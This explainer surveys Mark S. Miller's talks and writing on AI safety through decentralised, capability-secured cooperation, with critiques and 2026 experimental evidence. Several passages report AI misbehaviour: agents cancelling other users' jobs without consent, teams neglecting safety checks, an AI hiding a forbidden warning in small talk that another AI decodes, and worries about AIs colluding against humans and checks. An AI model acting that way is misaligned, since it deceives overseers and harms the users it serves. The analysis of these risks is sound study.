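# Mark S. Miller's talks and podcast appearances on AI safety and cooperation

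## Who is Mark S. Miller, and where has he spoken about AI?

Mark S. Miller is a computer scientist who designs secure programming languages and studies how markets could work inside computer systems. He is chief scientist of Agoric, a company that builds software for smart contracts (agreements written as programs that carry out their own terms). He is also a senior fellow of the Foresight Institute, a non-profit that has promoted and tried to steer powerful new technologies since 1987. From 2018 to 2025 he spoke about artificial intelligence in talks, seminars and podcasts, mostly for Foresight.

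Miller thinks the danger of AI lies in any single agent gaining unchecked power. He wants many different minds, human and artificial, to cooperate under rules enforced by secure computers, whereas much writing on AI safety is about how to give one very powerful system the right goals. Most of the ideas behind his approach are older than the current debate about AI, and some go back to the 1970s.

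### From Xanadu to Agoric

In 1977 Miller was working with Ted Nelson on Xanadu, a plan for worldwide hypertext publishing that predates the web. With George Orwell's *1984* in mind, both men feared that electronic publishing could become a tool of censorship. That year *Scientific American* described RSA, an encryption method that lets people send private messages and sign them. Miller requested the research paper, but it never came. He told the Epicenter podcast, in an interview that Agoric later published, that part of the US security apparatus had decided to stop its release. So he went to MIT, got a copy, photocopied it at several copy shops while handling it only with gloves, and mailed the copies anonymously to hobbyist computer groups and magazines. Early in 1978 the government relented and the paper appeared in a journal. Miller says he has no particular reason to believe his mailing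 had any effect. But he calls the episode radicalising, and it convinced him that cryptography could protect individuals from large institutions.

Miller spent part of the 1980s at the Xerox Palo Alto Research Center and later was the main designer of E, a language for secure programs that run across many machines. The US still restricted cryptography exports when E came out, so his group shipped it from the United States without the encryption, and a collaborator on Anguilla put the encryption back. Foresight Institute's page *Mark Miller* also notes that he was a research scientist at Google and joined the JavaScript standards committee in 2007. Agoric's *Founders of Web3* dates his first company, Agorics, to 1994 and its revival as Agoric to 2018. He and Agoric co-founder Dean Tribble appeared on Foresight Institute's podcast episode *The Agoric Approach to Computing*, about the smart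 contracts they had in mind in the mid-1990s, before blockchains existed.

### Programs that trade

The name "Agoric" comes from Miller's work with K. Eric Drexler, the engineer who popularised nanotechnology. Miller was explaining to Drexler why programmers like encapsulation. In object-oriented programming, an "object" is data bundled with the code that works on it. Encapsulation means that the rest of the program can send the object requests but cannot alter its data directly. Drexler answered that this sounded like the economist Friedrich Hayek on property rights. Hayek argued that people make plans without knowing each other's, and that these plans conflict less if each person has some resources that nobody else may touch. Programmers who have never met have the same problem when someone combines their code.

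The two men started work in 1983, by Miller's account in *Fireside chat with Mark Miller @ Vision Weekend US 2024* (2025), and published three papers in 1988. Miller and Drexler (1988), in *Markets and Computation*, laid out the general scheme, agoric computing: software organised as a market in which programs trade resources and services. (An agora was a Greek marketplace.)

"Trade" here means bookkeeping in which each object has an account. The owner of a machine charges objects for storage and processor time. Each object passes its costs on to the object that requested its service, and may add a royalty for its author. The person who wanted the result pays the final bill. If that person also owns the machine and the software, the currency circulates and serves only to show which activities cost more than they are worth. To take part, an object needs only one rule, which is to do a job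 only when it earns more than the inputs cost.

An object can store a result or recompute it for each request. If *s* is the hourly rent for storage, *r* the number of requests per hour and *c* the cost of each recomputation, storing is cheaper when *s* < *r* × *c*. With ten requests an hour and a recomputing cost of 2, the object should store the result at any rent below 20. If other programs bid the price of memory up to 25, it should discard the result. This decision requires no information about those programs except the price.

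In *Incentive Engineering for Computational Resource Management*, Drexler and Miller (1988) worked out two such markets in detail. One auctions processor time, with bids that can rise automatically until the machine accepts them. The other charges rent for memory. Objects pay retainers to the objects they need, and the system evicts any object that cannot cover its rent. This solves a well-known problem in which two useless objects on different machines refer to each other, so both appear to be needed. Neither has income from outside the pair, so the system eventually evicts both.

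Miller and Drexler expected small objects in such a system to band together into the equivalent of firms instead of trading individually, because accounting for small jobs would use more resources than it saved. They described the result as "islands of central direction in a sea of trade".

These ideas may suit a world of humans and AIs partly because the economics they relied on concerns agents with different knowledge and goals, and does not require the agents to be human. They wanted to connect the software market to the ordinary one, so that people could sell services to programs and programs could hire people for problems that need human insight. They also thought software markets had an advantage over human ones, because a computer system can make some kinds of theft impossible, while a legal system can only punish theft after the fact. They already regarded human society as the most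 intelligent system known, which became the central idea of Miller's AI talks.

Miller and Drexler's evidence was modest, and they admitted that analogy alone was not enough to support their argument. They cited laboratory auctions in which people who could only bid and accept still converged quickly on the prices that theory predicts, and a similar result by Spencer Star with simple programs as the traders. These results are decent evidence that crude traders can find a price, but they reveal little about whether very capable agents would follow the market's rules when they could gain more by breaking them. That was hardly the worry in 1988, when Miller and Drexler (1988), in *Comparative Ecology*, hoped to use markets to evolve AI systems more competent than any that people could design directly.

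Miller has since changed his order of priority, saying in the Epicenter interview that a system of rights has to come before prices. Inside a company like Google, programs can report how urgent their own work is, because the company has other ways of dealing with anyone who abuses the system. Strangers on an open network have no such recourse. He said that Ethereum, a blockchain, charges for every computation mainly to prevent terrible uses of the machine, and that efficiency is secondary.

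In the same interview, Miller gave an early version of an argument about AI. A host pointed out that DeepMind's AI had cut cooling costs in Google's data centres by 40 percent, and asked whether AIs might soon plan better than markets. Miller did not know the system and answered by analogy with the socialist planning debates of the 1940s and 1950s. Advocates of central planning had expected computers to make it workable, he said, but they compared a planner with computers to the market of their own day. They forgot that everyone in the market would have computers too, which would make the market harder to plan. He added that programs in the data centres had never made local decisions about temperature, so the AI was competing with bad planning rather than a market.

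The reply is good as long as no planner gets far ahead of everyone else. Miller treated that condition as an open question, to be asked whenever a planner has better technology than the agents it directs. His later disagreement with Eliezer Yudkowsky, who expects catastrophe unless someone controls advanced AI, is about much the same question.

### Object capabilities

Programs with different owners need a way to deal with each other without being able to take whatever they want. Since 1988, Miller's answer has been the object capability, an unforgeable reference that both points to a piece of software and gives its holder permission to use it. In *Markets and Computation*, an object can get access to another in only three ways: its creator supplies the reference at the start, it receives the reference in a message from an object that already has it, or it creates the other object itself.

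Suppose A is a word processor, B is a spelling checker from a company the user has never heard of, and C is a letter. A holds references to B and C, and B starts with no references. To get the letter checked, A sends B a message that includes the reference to C. B can now use the letter, but not the user's other letters, the photographs or the network connection, because it has no reference to them and cannot make one up. Guessing a file's name doesn't help, because a name carries no permission under this scheme. A more cautious programmer could have A create a go-between, D, which passes along requests to read the letter and refuses requests to change it. A would then send B the reference to D instead of C.

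On a conventional desktop system, by contrast, a program inherits all the permissions of the person who starts it. The same spelling checker could delete the photographs or send every letter to a stranger, even though it needs only one document. If the company behind it is dishonest, or an attacker finds a bug in it, everything the user can reach is exposed.

Capabilities limit the damage but still allow many smaller harms. B can garble the letter if A gives it the power to write. B can also pass the reference on to any object it can contact. Somebody still has to decide who gets which references, and may decide badly.

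Developers also cannot add this protection later. Miller and Drexler explained why running a secure language on top of an insecure system fails: security consists of things that programs are unable to do, and a new layer cannot take abilities away from the layer beneath it. Programs inside the secure language are safe from one another, but a program on the level below can ignore the language and tamper with all of them. *Artificial General Intelligence*, the report by Duettmann, Karp and colleagues on a June 2019 Foresight strategy meeting, lists Miller as an author and makes a similar recommendation: a system that manages permissions must be built from the start to give each part only the access it needs. Miller has been trying to bring this to ordinary programmers through SES, a version of JavaScript that lets one program run another's code with only the authority the first program grants.

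### The appearances

Before giving talks on AI, Miller covered the subject in *Cyber, Nano, and AGI Risks: Decentralized Approaches to Reducing Risks*, a paper he wrote with Christine Peterson, co-founder of Foresight Institute, and Allison Duettmann, now its president. (AGI is artificial general intelligence, AI with abilities as broad as a human's.) Foresight presented the paper at a colloquium on catastrophic risk at UCLA in March 2017. The talks began in 2018 with Foresight's *Civilization as relevant superintelligence*.

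Several of the later dates have to be inferred. The page for Foresight Institute's *Existential Hope Scenarios*, a session on AI with Jessica Cussins and De Kai, gives no date, but the institute lists the session among its 2018 gatherings, next to talks from that year's Vision Weekend, its main conference series. Despite the similar name, the session is not part of the Existential Hope Podcast, an interview show. Miller's podcast episodes are on that show's sister feed, Foresight Institute Radio.

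Foresight Institute's *Intelligent Cooperation Intro* opened a monthly seminar on draft chapters of a book by Duettmann, Miller and Peterson, which became *Gaming the Future*. The speakers discussed the SolarWinds hack, which came to light in December 2020, and Foresight lists the seminar recordings under 2021. Foresight followed it with *Progress on Intelligent Cooperation in 2021*. Duettmann, Miller and Peterson all appear in Foresight's *What's at Stake in the Game?*, which came from the book club and is undated.

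Foresight Institute's *Computational Markets & Agoric Systems* comes from a San Francisco workshop on 4–5 October. It could be from either 2022 or 2023, because Foresight held technical meetings on cryptography, security and AI in both years. Foresight's *Fireside Chat on Computational Market Places* was probably recorded between that talk and the 2024 chat, because it appears between them in Foresight's list of Miller's recordings, which appears to run from newest to oldest. Foresight's *Paperclips and Pyramids* is dated 2023 in a podcast directory. Miller's debate with Yudkowsky, Foresight's *ASI Risks*, is the longest recording, at more than four hours.

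| Date | Title | Occasion and format | Surviving record |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 May 2018 | *Civilization as relevant superintelligence* | Foresight talk, later a podcast episode | Recording, short description |
| 2018 | *Existential Hope Scenarios* | Session with Cussins and De Kai, probably at Vision Weekend | Recording only |
| About the start of 2021 | *Intelligent Cooperation Intro* | Online seminar with Peterson and Duettmann | Written summary |
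| About the end of 2021 | *Progress on Intelligent Cooperation in 2021* | Recorded session with Peterson | Recording only |
| Undated | *What's at Stake in the Game?* | *Gaming the Future* book club, podcast episode | Short description |
| October 2022 or 2023 | *Computational Markets & Agoric Systems* | Workshop talk, San Francisco | Abstract |
| 20 October 2023 | *Paperclips and Pyramids* | Podcast, 49 minutes | Description with highlights |
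| Undated, probably 2022–2024 | *Fireside Chat on Computational Market Places* | Intelligent Cooperation Workshop | One-paragraph description |
| 2024 (video 3 February 2025) | *Fireside chat with Mark Miller* | Vision Weekend US, 24 minutes | Full transcript |
| March 2025 | Panel discussion | San Francisco | No full transcript |
| 24 September 2025 (podcast release) | *ASI Risks* | Debate with Yudkowsky, Peterson moderating | Recording, description |

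Most of the descriptions come from Foresight, and they give Miller's topics and conclusions more often than his reasoning. The 2024 transcript is by far the best evidence of how he argues, but it needs some care. Its publisher confused him with an executive at Viasat, a satellite company, and at one point the transcript quotes him as calling the world's software "not only insecure, it's insecure". The second "insecure" was almost certainly meant to be "insecurable", the word used in the seminar summary from about 2021.

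## Why does Miller call civilization a superintelligence?

Miller developed this argument partly in response to *Superintelligence* (2014), in which the philosopher Nick Bostrom examined what might happen if machines became far more intelligent than people. In *Fireside chat with Mark Miller @ Vision Weekend US 2024*, Miller said that reading the book was one of the things that provoked him into the work that led to *Gaming the Future*. He credited Bostrom with starting many of the current conversations about AI. He also warned that he would "exaggerate for clarity", because he was describing his own reaction and not necessarily Bostrom's view.

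In the exaggerated version of Bostrom's argument, one superintelligent AI emerges before any other and takes complete power over the world forever. Bostrom argues at length that the alternatives are unlikely, then asks wise philosophers to work out a utility function (a formula that ranks outcomes) that will make this permanent dictator kind. Miller called this a "very totalitarian view of the future" and expected any attempt to pursue it to go very badly.

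The exaggerated jibe about philosophers is mostly unfair to Bostrom, who doubted that anyone could write human values down correctly and gave more attention to having the AI work out what people would want on reflection. The objection to permanent control still holds, because nobody could remove a dictator who had misjudged what people want.

Miller also agreed with much of Bostrom's account of the problem. He expects the world to contain superintelligences with minds very unlike human ones, and thinks things could go very badly if those that mean harm gain power. But he denies that this is new. He said such minds are "called human institutions" and that people have lived with them throughout history.

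### Strange minds that people learned to live with

A company or a state can do things that none of its members could do alone. In the book's second chapter, Foresight Institute's *Overview*, Duettmann, Miller and Peterson attribute this to institutions, which give people signals about what would be useful to do when they cannot see each other's plans. For Miller's San Francisco workshop talk, Foresight Institute described civilization as the superintelligent ecosystem that emerges from this cooperation.

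The economist Glen Weyl, who gave one of the seminars behind the book, makes a similar case. In the Harvard Gazette's *Rethinking and reframing superintelligence* (2025), he counts religions, governments and corporations as superintelligent. His example is Kaizen, a system that Japanese factories adopted after the Second World War. Managers gave workers carefully chosen information about the wider production process, so workers could improve their own step without understanding everything that goes into a car.

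By the 2018 talk, Miller had turned this idea into an approach to AI safety. According to Foresight Institute's description of the talk, nobody yet knows how to align an AGI, but people have experience aligning organisations. Foresight adds that some people consider corporations to be AIs already, since the law treats them as persons. That is a weak reason, because legal personhood lets a company own property and sign contracts, and even a shell company with no staff has it.

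Miller and Bostrom also define superintelligence differently. Bostrom's book includes a category of collective superintelligence, but he reserved it for systems that vastly outperform anything that exists now, which excludes present-day civilization by definition. Miller's looser usage is harmless as long as the lessons learned from institutions also apply to AI.

Until a few hundred years ago, Miller said in the 2024 chat, large institutions were mostly "tools of terrible oppression". He said people then invented better ones, including democracy, the rule of law, separation of powers, individual rights, separation of duties, auditing and double-entry bookkeeping. All of them divide power and set rules that let the separate parts work together in ways that serve people better.

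The more ordinary items on the list show most clearly how this works. In double-entry bookkeeping, a clerk enters every transaction in two accounts, so anyone who falsifies one entry leaves a mismatch. Under separation of duties, one employee approves a payment and another sends it, so a thief needs an accomplice. The employer doesn't have to know what either employee wants, which makes the method especially useful for dealing with an AI whose goals nobody can read. But if the two employees collude, the payment looks legitimate.

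### Madison and the problem of alignment

In the October 2023 podcast *Paperclips and Pyramids*, Miller treated the paperclip scenario as a misconception about AI risk. In this thought experiment, an AI whose only goal is to make paperclips converts the whole world into them. Miller's main worry was still unchecked power, but he put more weight on the rules that govern power than on dividing it. According to Foresight Institute's summary, he held that dispersing power is not enough and that institutions must also be structured well, as they are under separation of powers. Power is also dispersed in a country split among warlords, for example.

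Miller takes his model of good structure from James Madison, one of the main designers of the US Constitution. *Cyber, Nano, and AGI Risks*, the 2017 paper by Peterson, Miller and Duettmann, opens with a passage from Madison that begins "If men were angels, no government would be necessary." Madison goes on to say that a government must first be able to control the governed, and then be made to control itself. According to Foresight Institute, Miller discussed this as an approach to the alignment problem in the undated workshop chat and contrasted it with the idea that one AI will take over. He also concluded from Hayek's parallel between software and society that anyone designing institutions for AIs should study how intelligence emerges in human institutions.

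In *Welcome New Players*, the AI chapter of the Foresight Institute book, Duettmann, Miller and Peterson give a fuller version of the argument. They suggest that Madison in effect saw large institutions as superintelligences "and was terrified of the value alignment problem". He and his colleagues responded by giving each official the least power necessary for the job (the same principle as object capabilities) and setting institutions against one another, rather than by trying to find better rulers. This made government slower, which the three authors think was worth it. The founders mainly wanted to avoid tyranny, and the three authors want the same modest goal for AI, which means preserving a world of many powers until later, wiser minds can improve on it.

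The precedent is less comforting than they suggest. They judge that the Constitution worked well enough for most US citizens to have better lives today. But its checks mainly protected people who already had some share of power. The Constitution left slavery in place for more than seventy years and required states to return people who had escaped. A balance of power among AIs could be just as stable and still do as little for humans who are not part of it.

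### Why a minority player would keep the rules

Miller explained why an AI would join such a system in the first seminar on the draft book, around the start of 2021. According to Foresight Institute's summary, he said that real AI development looks quite different from the usual picture of AI risk, because people are building many systems for particular tasks, inside a society that adapts along with them. He said that as these systems become more intelligent, they will, like people now, pursue their goals in a world that other agents have largely shaped.

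The finished book, Foresight Institute's *Gaming the Future*, came out in 2022. Duettmann (2024) posted a simplified version on the forum LessWrong. Foresight revised the online chapter on AI after the book came out, so some of the chapter's passages are newer than the book.

In that chapter the three authors argue that a small player has an interest in upholding the rules, because the rules let it make use of everyone else's efforts. They accept the view of Steve Omohundro, an AI researcher who later discussed the chapter at the book club, that almost any advanced AI will want to keep existing and to acquire resources. They say this is no problem as long as AIs can pursue these aims only through voluntary cooperation, and conclude that in such a world nobody needs to worry about the AIs' goals.

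A simple formula, not part of the original argument, makes the reasoning easier to check. Let *T* be what an agent expects to gain by continuing to trade, *W* what it would win by seizing power, *L* what it would lose in a failed attempt, and *p* the chance of success. The agent does better by keeping the rules when *T* > *p* × *W* − (1 − *p*) × *L*. Suppose *T* is 10, *W* is 1,000 and *L* is 10. A small agent with a 1 percent chance of success expects to gain only 0.1 from an attempt, so it keeps trading, whatever its goals are.

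If twenty such agents can combine, with a 60 percent chance of success and an equal share of the prize, 50 each, then each expects 0.6 × 50 − 0.4 × 10 = 26 from the attempt, which is more than 10. All twenty are still small, so the argument needs agents that are both small and bad at conspiring. The authors state the size condition themselves, saying that if one entity grows until the rest of the world is not much bigger, the shared expectation that everyone will deal voluntarily can collapse.

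By 2024 Miller had added the condition that there be "lots of different kinds of mind architectures", each with its own peculiar goals and each in a minority. This variety might make conspiracy harder, since very different minds may find it harder to agree and trust each other, though he did not say this explicitly.

The chapter also includes a table of six techniques a principal (whoever makes a request) can use to align an agent (whoever carries it out). The techniques are meant to apply to both humans and computers. The examples and weaknesses below are illustrations and do not come from the chapter.

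| Technique | Hiring a builder | Using an AI agent | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Select the agent | Check references | Compare test results | The agent behaves well only during the test |
| Inspect its internals | Interview the builder | Study the model's code and internal activity | Nobody understands enough of what is there |
| Allow certain actions | Hand over one key | Give access to one folder | The agent does damage inside the folder |
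| Explain the request | Draw up a plan | Write clear instructions | The instructions leave out something important |
| Reward cooperation | Pay on completion | Reward good results in training | The agent gets the reward without doing the job |
| Monitor the effects | Visit the site | Review a log of actions | The harm comes before the review |

The paper argues that a principal should combine techniques so that the strengths of one cover the weaknesses of another. For example, a principal who limits what an agent may do still has to look at the agent's incentives, because it might profit from misusing the permissions it has.

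They acknowledge that AI could undermine the techniques. They describe an experiment by Christian Schroeder de Witt and colleagues in which an AI had bad inside information about Microsoft that it was not supposed to disclose. When asked whether to invest, it remarked on clouds on the horizon. Humans took this for small talk, but a second AI worked out the hidden warning. They also expect that AIs may be able to read each other's source code and prove how the other will act, which people cannot do. That could support new institutions or let AIs "out-cooperate" humans.

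### Institutions are made of people

The most detailed reply to the book, Peter McCluskey's *Cooperation with and between AGI's* (2022), on his blog Bayesian Investor, takes up this last worry. McCluskey pointed out that the US Constitution works only because politicians have a limited ability to collude. He expected AIs to have better tools for cooperating, and so probably to cooperate more with one another than with us. He compared humans to cats, which are good at getting people to feed them but have no say when people agree to spay them. Miller and his co-authors blame the mistreatment of animals on the lack of any voluntary framework between species, and hope that people can set one up with AIs in time. McCluskey asks what would make the AIs keep to it.

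He saw some promise in Drexler's proposals for preventing collusion, such as having varied AIs critique one another and giving each only the information its task requires. He gave these a 50 percent chance of working long enough for people to find a more stable solution.

Another weakness of Miller's historical evidence is that every institution in it consists of people. Soldiers can refuse to fire on a crowd, a clerk can leak a document, and even a tyrant wants the air to stay breathable. McCluskey wrote that he would much rather live under an AI dictator with Vladimir Putin's goals than be dead, because he and Putin share an enormous number of goals simply by being human. An AI might share far fewer. Miller is right that institutions don't think like people, but none of his historical examples could function without people.

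Rulers have also needed people as workers, soldiers and taxpayers, which gave the population bargaining power. Some of the progress that Miller credits to clever rules may have come from this dependence. If AIs do the work and the fighting, the rules might remain while rulers lose their reason to obey them. *The Political-Economic Risks of AI* (Carvalho, 2025) explores an unlikely but extreme case of this kind, in which human-level AI concentrates the world economy and breaks democratic institutions. After a workshop on the subject, the computer scientist David Duvenaud said that nobody had yet proposed an especially plausible path on which human interests are respected after AGI (Schwartz Reisman Institute, *David Duvenaud reflects on post-AGI workshop*).

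Courts and elections may also be too slow to check an AI, since they take months or years and an AI could do a great deal in that time. Miller and his co-authors would probably use other AIs as the checks, since they quote Drexler's suggestion that "AI systems can control AI systems". This would solve the speed problem but make collusion matter even more.

### What groups of AI agents do in practice

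Experiments can now test parts of this. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) had either a single AI agent or a team of nine build a program to decide which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a deadly reaction to infection. One agent managed the team, the other eight each wrote part of the program, and all nine ran on the same model. The program was supposed to catch at least 95 percent of sepsis cases and cost at most $1,000 per patient on average. No program could do both, so the agents had to decide how much safety to give up. Of the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis, and treating 27 of them at $4,000 each already costs $1,080 per patient when averaged over all 100.

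The teams gave up more than the single agents did. With Anthropic's Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models, the team's share of cases caught was about 59 percentage points lower than the single agent's. The gap was about 35 points for two other models and 5 or less for the remaining two. On a second task, a news recommender that had to trade off readership against misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, and the other models had gaps of 12 to 17.

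On the sepsis task, most of the gap came from diffusion of responsibility. Agents in teams were less likely to test the assembled program, and when they found a problem outside their own part, they more often left it alone. Across the models, the single agent's average advantage shrank from 24 points to 4 once the researchers accounted for whether any agent had tested the program, noticed harm and tried to fix it. These behaviours explained the gap less well on the recommender task.

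Peer review, safety review, and telling every agent that it was responsible for safety did not reliably help. A group chat helped somewhat with two models on the sepsis task. The most reliable remedy was to appoint one agent as safety lead and have the manager write a safety specification for everyone. In a third set of tasks, writing consulting proposals, an ethics lead who sat outside the normal chain of command, much like an independent auditor, had a similar effect.

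This is good evidence for the claim in *Paperclips and Pyramids* that structure matters as well as division. But it fits poorly with the principle of least power. Part of the trouble was that each programmer had a narrow job and mostly stuck to it, and the safety lead was effective partly because it could change any file. All the agents also had the same goals, so the teams resembled a badly organised company more than a society of strangers.

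*Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) came closer to the world Miller describes by giving each agent a different user to serve. It compared these teams with a single coordinator serving every user, in 77 scenarios across four settings. In one setting, 4 to 16 researchers shared a computing budget too small for all their jobs. With Claude Opus 5, teams whose agents could message each other achieved 30 percent of the best possible value, compared with 64 percent for the coordinator. With Claude Sonnet 5, the figures were 12 and 32 percent. Many agents in the larger teams never acted. GPT and Qwen agents cancelled or shrank other users' jobs without consent between 3.9 and 7.1 times per run, while Opus 5 agents never did.

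These results are evidence against the idea that agents with different goals will work out how to cooperate well by themselves. They are weaker evidence against Miller's full proposal, because the budget had no owners or prices and agents could cancel each other's work. A market like the one he and Drexler designed would give each user an account and prevent agents from interfering with other people's jobs. The scoring also differs from Miller's standard, under which a change that leaves someone worse off is not an improvement. Runs in which agents interfered with others' jobs usually scored higher because the score was the total value of the completed work.

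Rules helped in two of the other settings. In a simulated clinic, where agents had to find urgent appointments in a full calendar, a set of shared procedures raised the Opus 5 teams' success rate from 70.5 to 95.3 percent. With the coordinator but not the procedures, the rate was 84.3 percent. In group bookings and food orders, agents often paid before reading a message with another user's request. The researchers reran failed attempts with software that blocked payment until the agent had read its messages, and 73 percent of the Opus 5 teams then honoured the request. When the attempts were rerun without changes, 45.5 percent did, and when only a lead agent could pay, 47.4 percent did. Here a rule enforced by software worked much better than putting one agent in charge, as Miller would have hoped. In the computing-budget setting, however, adding a lead agent improved the Claude teams' results.

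There is also a little evidence on variety from an experiment in *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026), in which groups of nine agents could complete up to eight jobs. Researchers gave all nine agents either the same number or different numbers. With different numbers, the average rose from 5.12 to 7.25 jobs for the model Sol and from 5.50 to 7.25 for Gemini, though a third model, Haiku, made the same choice every time. The overall set of prompts stayed the same and only their distribution among the groups changed, so the gain came from showing different things to agents in the same group. Miller has a much larger difference in mind. The teams in all three studies consisted of copies of one model, so none of the studies tested whether a mixture of truly different minds would cooperate better or collude less.

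## Can secure computers and open AI models keep power divided?

Cooperation is voluntary only if each party can refuse it, and people find it hard to refuse if an attacker can take over their computers. Miller's argument that a minority player will keep the rules therefore depends on machines that can enforce them. In the practical half of his chat at Foresight Institute's Vision Weekend US 2024, he explained how he hopes to get such machines and why he wants AI models to be open to everyone.

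### The case for secure systems

In *Fireside chat with Mark Miller @ Vision Weekend US 2024*, Miller disputed the belief, held by many people including security experts, that nobody can build a secure computer system and that the best anyone can do is manage the insecurity. He called it "demonstrably wrong". He asked which side wins a long arms race between attack and defence, and said that in cryptography defenders have an exponential advantage, which "may as well be absolute". With an ideal cipher, each extra bit in the key doubles the number of keys an attacker has to try, so ten extra bits make the attacker's job about a thousand times harder, while the defender's work barely increases.

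Miller thinks attackers have the advantage in the software that most of the world runs on. He calls this software "insecurable", which presumably means that no series of patches will ever make it safe. According to Foresight Institute's summary of the seminar held around the start of 2021, he said that engineers have known how to build secure systems since the 1970s, but that markets reward only functionality.

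He expected the economics to change, and pointed to the recent SolarWinds attack, in which intruders hid malicious code in a software update and used it to get into government agencies and companies. He noted that states had so far used such attacks to spy, not to disrupt. He also predicted that automated AI hacking software would soon be in circulation, constantly testing every system far harder than anyone had before.

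In *Computational Markets & Agoric Systems*, Miller again said that human effort still limited how many weaknesses attackers could exploit, but that AI was already changing that. This talk almost certainly dates from October 2022. *2023 Intelligent Cooperation Workshop* (Duettmann, Peterson and Miller, 2023) puts the 2023 workshop in July and mentions an earlier one in 2022. The report also covers Miller's chat on computational market places, so that chat took place in July 2023.

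By the 2024 chat, Miller thought machine learning and automated code analysis were already "well past the thresholds" needed to bring down civilization. Two years later, AI-assisted attacks have become much more common, but nothing on that scale has happened.

### What the seL4 proof covers

Miller's main example of a secure system is seL4, a small kernel. A kernel is the part of an operating system that controls the hardware and keeps programs apart. seL4's developers have a computer-checked proof that its code meets its specification. On some processors the proof extends to the binary code that the machine runs, so a compiler bug cannot invalidate it. The developers point out that the proof rules out whole classes of common bugs, such as buffer overflows, in which a program writes past the end of the memory set aside for it. Miller said the proof took much more work than writing the kernel.

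The proof covers every possible input, whereas testing covers only the inputs somebody tried. A cleverer attacker gains nothing by searching the kernel's code for longer, which makes this kind of defence especially attractive against AI. But the proof depends on several assumptions, listed in seL4's *What the Proofs Assume*.

| Assumption | What could go wrong |
|---|---|
| About 340 lines of assembly code (on ARM processors) are correct | A mistake where programs enter or leave the kernel |
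| About 1,200 lines of start-up code are correct | The kernel begins in a bad state |
| The hardware works as the model describes | A faulty or altered chip breaks the rules |
| Other devices with direct access to memory behave well | A network card overwrites the kernel |
| Timing gives away no secrets (for the proof of confidentiality only) | A program works out a secret from how long an operation takes |

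An attack called Rowhammer exploits the assumption about hardware. Memory chips hold bits as small electric charges in tightly packed rows. A program that accesses the same rows repeatedly and very fast can disturb a neighbouring row and flip bits there, even without permission to write to it. If a flipped bit belongs to the kernel's record of who may use what, the attacker may get access that the kernel never granted, even though the kernel's code contains no mistake. The developers make a similar point about cosmic rays, which can also change memory, but an attacker can choose which part of memory to target, while cosmic rays strike at random.

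Miller said that, as far as anyone knows, seL4 has no flaws. That is fair for the code the proof covers, but not for a whole computer. A mail program running on seL4 can still send a message to the wrong person, because the kernel can only stop it from damaging other programs. Developers would also have to rebuild a lot of software to take advantage of the kernel, and the market that Miller blames for today's poor computer security has given few companies a reason to pay for that.

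### Cryptography's difficult year

Miller's other example was cryptography, which he said had "an excellent track record going back to the RSA papers". The events of 2026 make that claim harder to defend.

In July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described an attack on HAWK, a digital signature scheme designed to resist quantum computers. HAWK was a candidate for a US standard and nobody had deployed it, but it had survived two years of expert review. The AI model Mythos Preview found the attack in about 60 hours for roughly $100,000, working with one researcher who was not an expert in this kind of cryptography.

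HAWK relies on a lattice, a regular grid of points in many dimensions. Earlier researchers had proved that a certain kind of hidden symmetry in the lattice would make an attack possible, but they did not know whether anyone could find one. Mythos Preview found one. For the smallest version of HAWK, this reduced the expected number of steps needed to recover a key from 2⁶⁴ to 2³⁸, a factor of about 67 million. The attack is still impractical against larger keys, and doubling the key size would restore the original strength. The defender therefore keeps an exponential advantage, but HAWK itself may not survive because larger keys remove much of the efficiency that made it attractive.

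In *Some thoughts about Anthropic's new cryptanalysis results*, the cryptographer Matthew Green (2026) found it worrying that the attack needed no fundamentally new mathematics, only a more thorough use of known tools. He was fairly confident about symmetric ciphers, in which both parties share a key, because their designers deliberately make them messy and hard to untangle. Public-key methods such as RSA need a neat mathematical problem with a hidden shortcut, and people have found only a handful of these. Green thought too few people had studied even the older problems to rule out a better attack.

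His caution soon looked justified. On 5 December, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI jointly announced that researchers at each company had independently found flaws in some of the cryptographic methods that protect internet traffic. The flaws are in the mathematics itself, so they have existed as long as the methods have. The companies said that the flaws pose no immediate threat to the public and do not affect the new US post-quantum standards. Tsai (2026), in *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory*, quotes Matthew Prince, the head of the internet company Cloudflare, who had been briefed and told people to assume that the problem concerns anything that uses RSA or elliptic curves, the other main family of public-key methods.

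How badly this damages Miller's claim depends on details that the companies are keeping secret. If the new attacks are faster but still exponential, longer keys would protect against them, as with HAWK. If they are truly efficient, RSA or its relatives are no longer secure. The official advice to switch to different mathematics doesn't show which is the case, since governments already wanted that switch because of quantum computers.

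Miller grouped seL4 and RSA together, but they offer different kinds of assurance. The developers of seL4 proved a theorem about their code, whereas confidence in RSA rests on decades of failed attempts to solve a problem that nobody has proved is hard. Those failures were always weaker evidence than a proof about what an AI could do. Otto (2026), in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*, sensibly concluded that organisations should be ready to change algorithms quickly instead of trusting any one of them. Even a quick change comes too late for some messages, because adversaries are already collecting encrypted data to read once they can.

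The same problem affects Miller's hopes for blockchains. At the seminar he spoke of a "Darwinism of the cryptosphere", in which attackers destroy weak systems quickly and the survivors are very secure. But this process removes only weaknesses that somebody has tried to exploit. Bitcoin and Ethereum both use elliptic-curve signatures to check who is spending money, and years of survival would not have revealed a flaw in these signatures that no attacker knew about.

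### Attack and defence in ordinary software

There is more evidence on ordinary software. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about fifteen tests, most of which measure how well a model can turn a software flaw into a working attack. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend, with a 90 percent confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. One test consists of 405 Ethereum smart contracts that attackers exploited between 2020 and 2025, and Mythos Preview succeeded on every flaw it tried. Contracts that have never been exploited might hold up better, since all of these had already failed once.

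Epoch AI was less sure that the model was a big advance at finding flaws. At 21 organisations, reports of serious flaws rose to 262 percent above their 2025 level in May, but spending on finding them had also risen sharply. In curl, a heavily checked data-transfer tool, the model found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms.

The curl result is some evidence against the idea that ordinary software is insecurable. It suggests that enough checking can bring a program close to the point where a very capable attacker finds almost nothing. But few programs are checked that thoroughly, and a failed search doesn't prove that no flaws remain.

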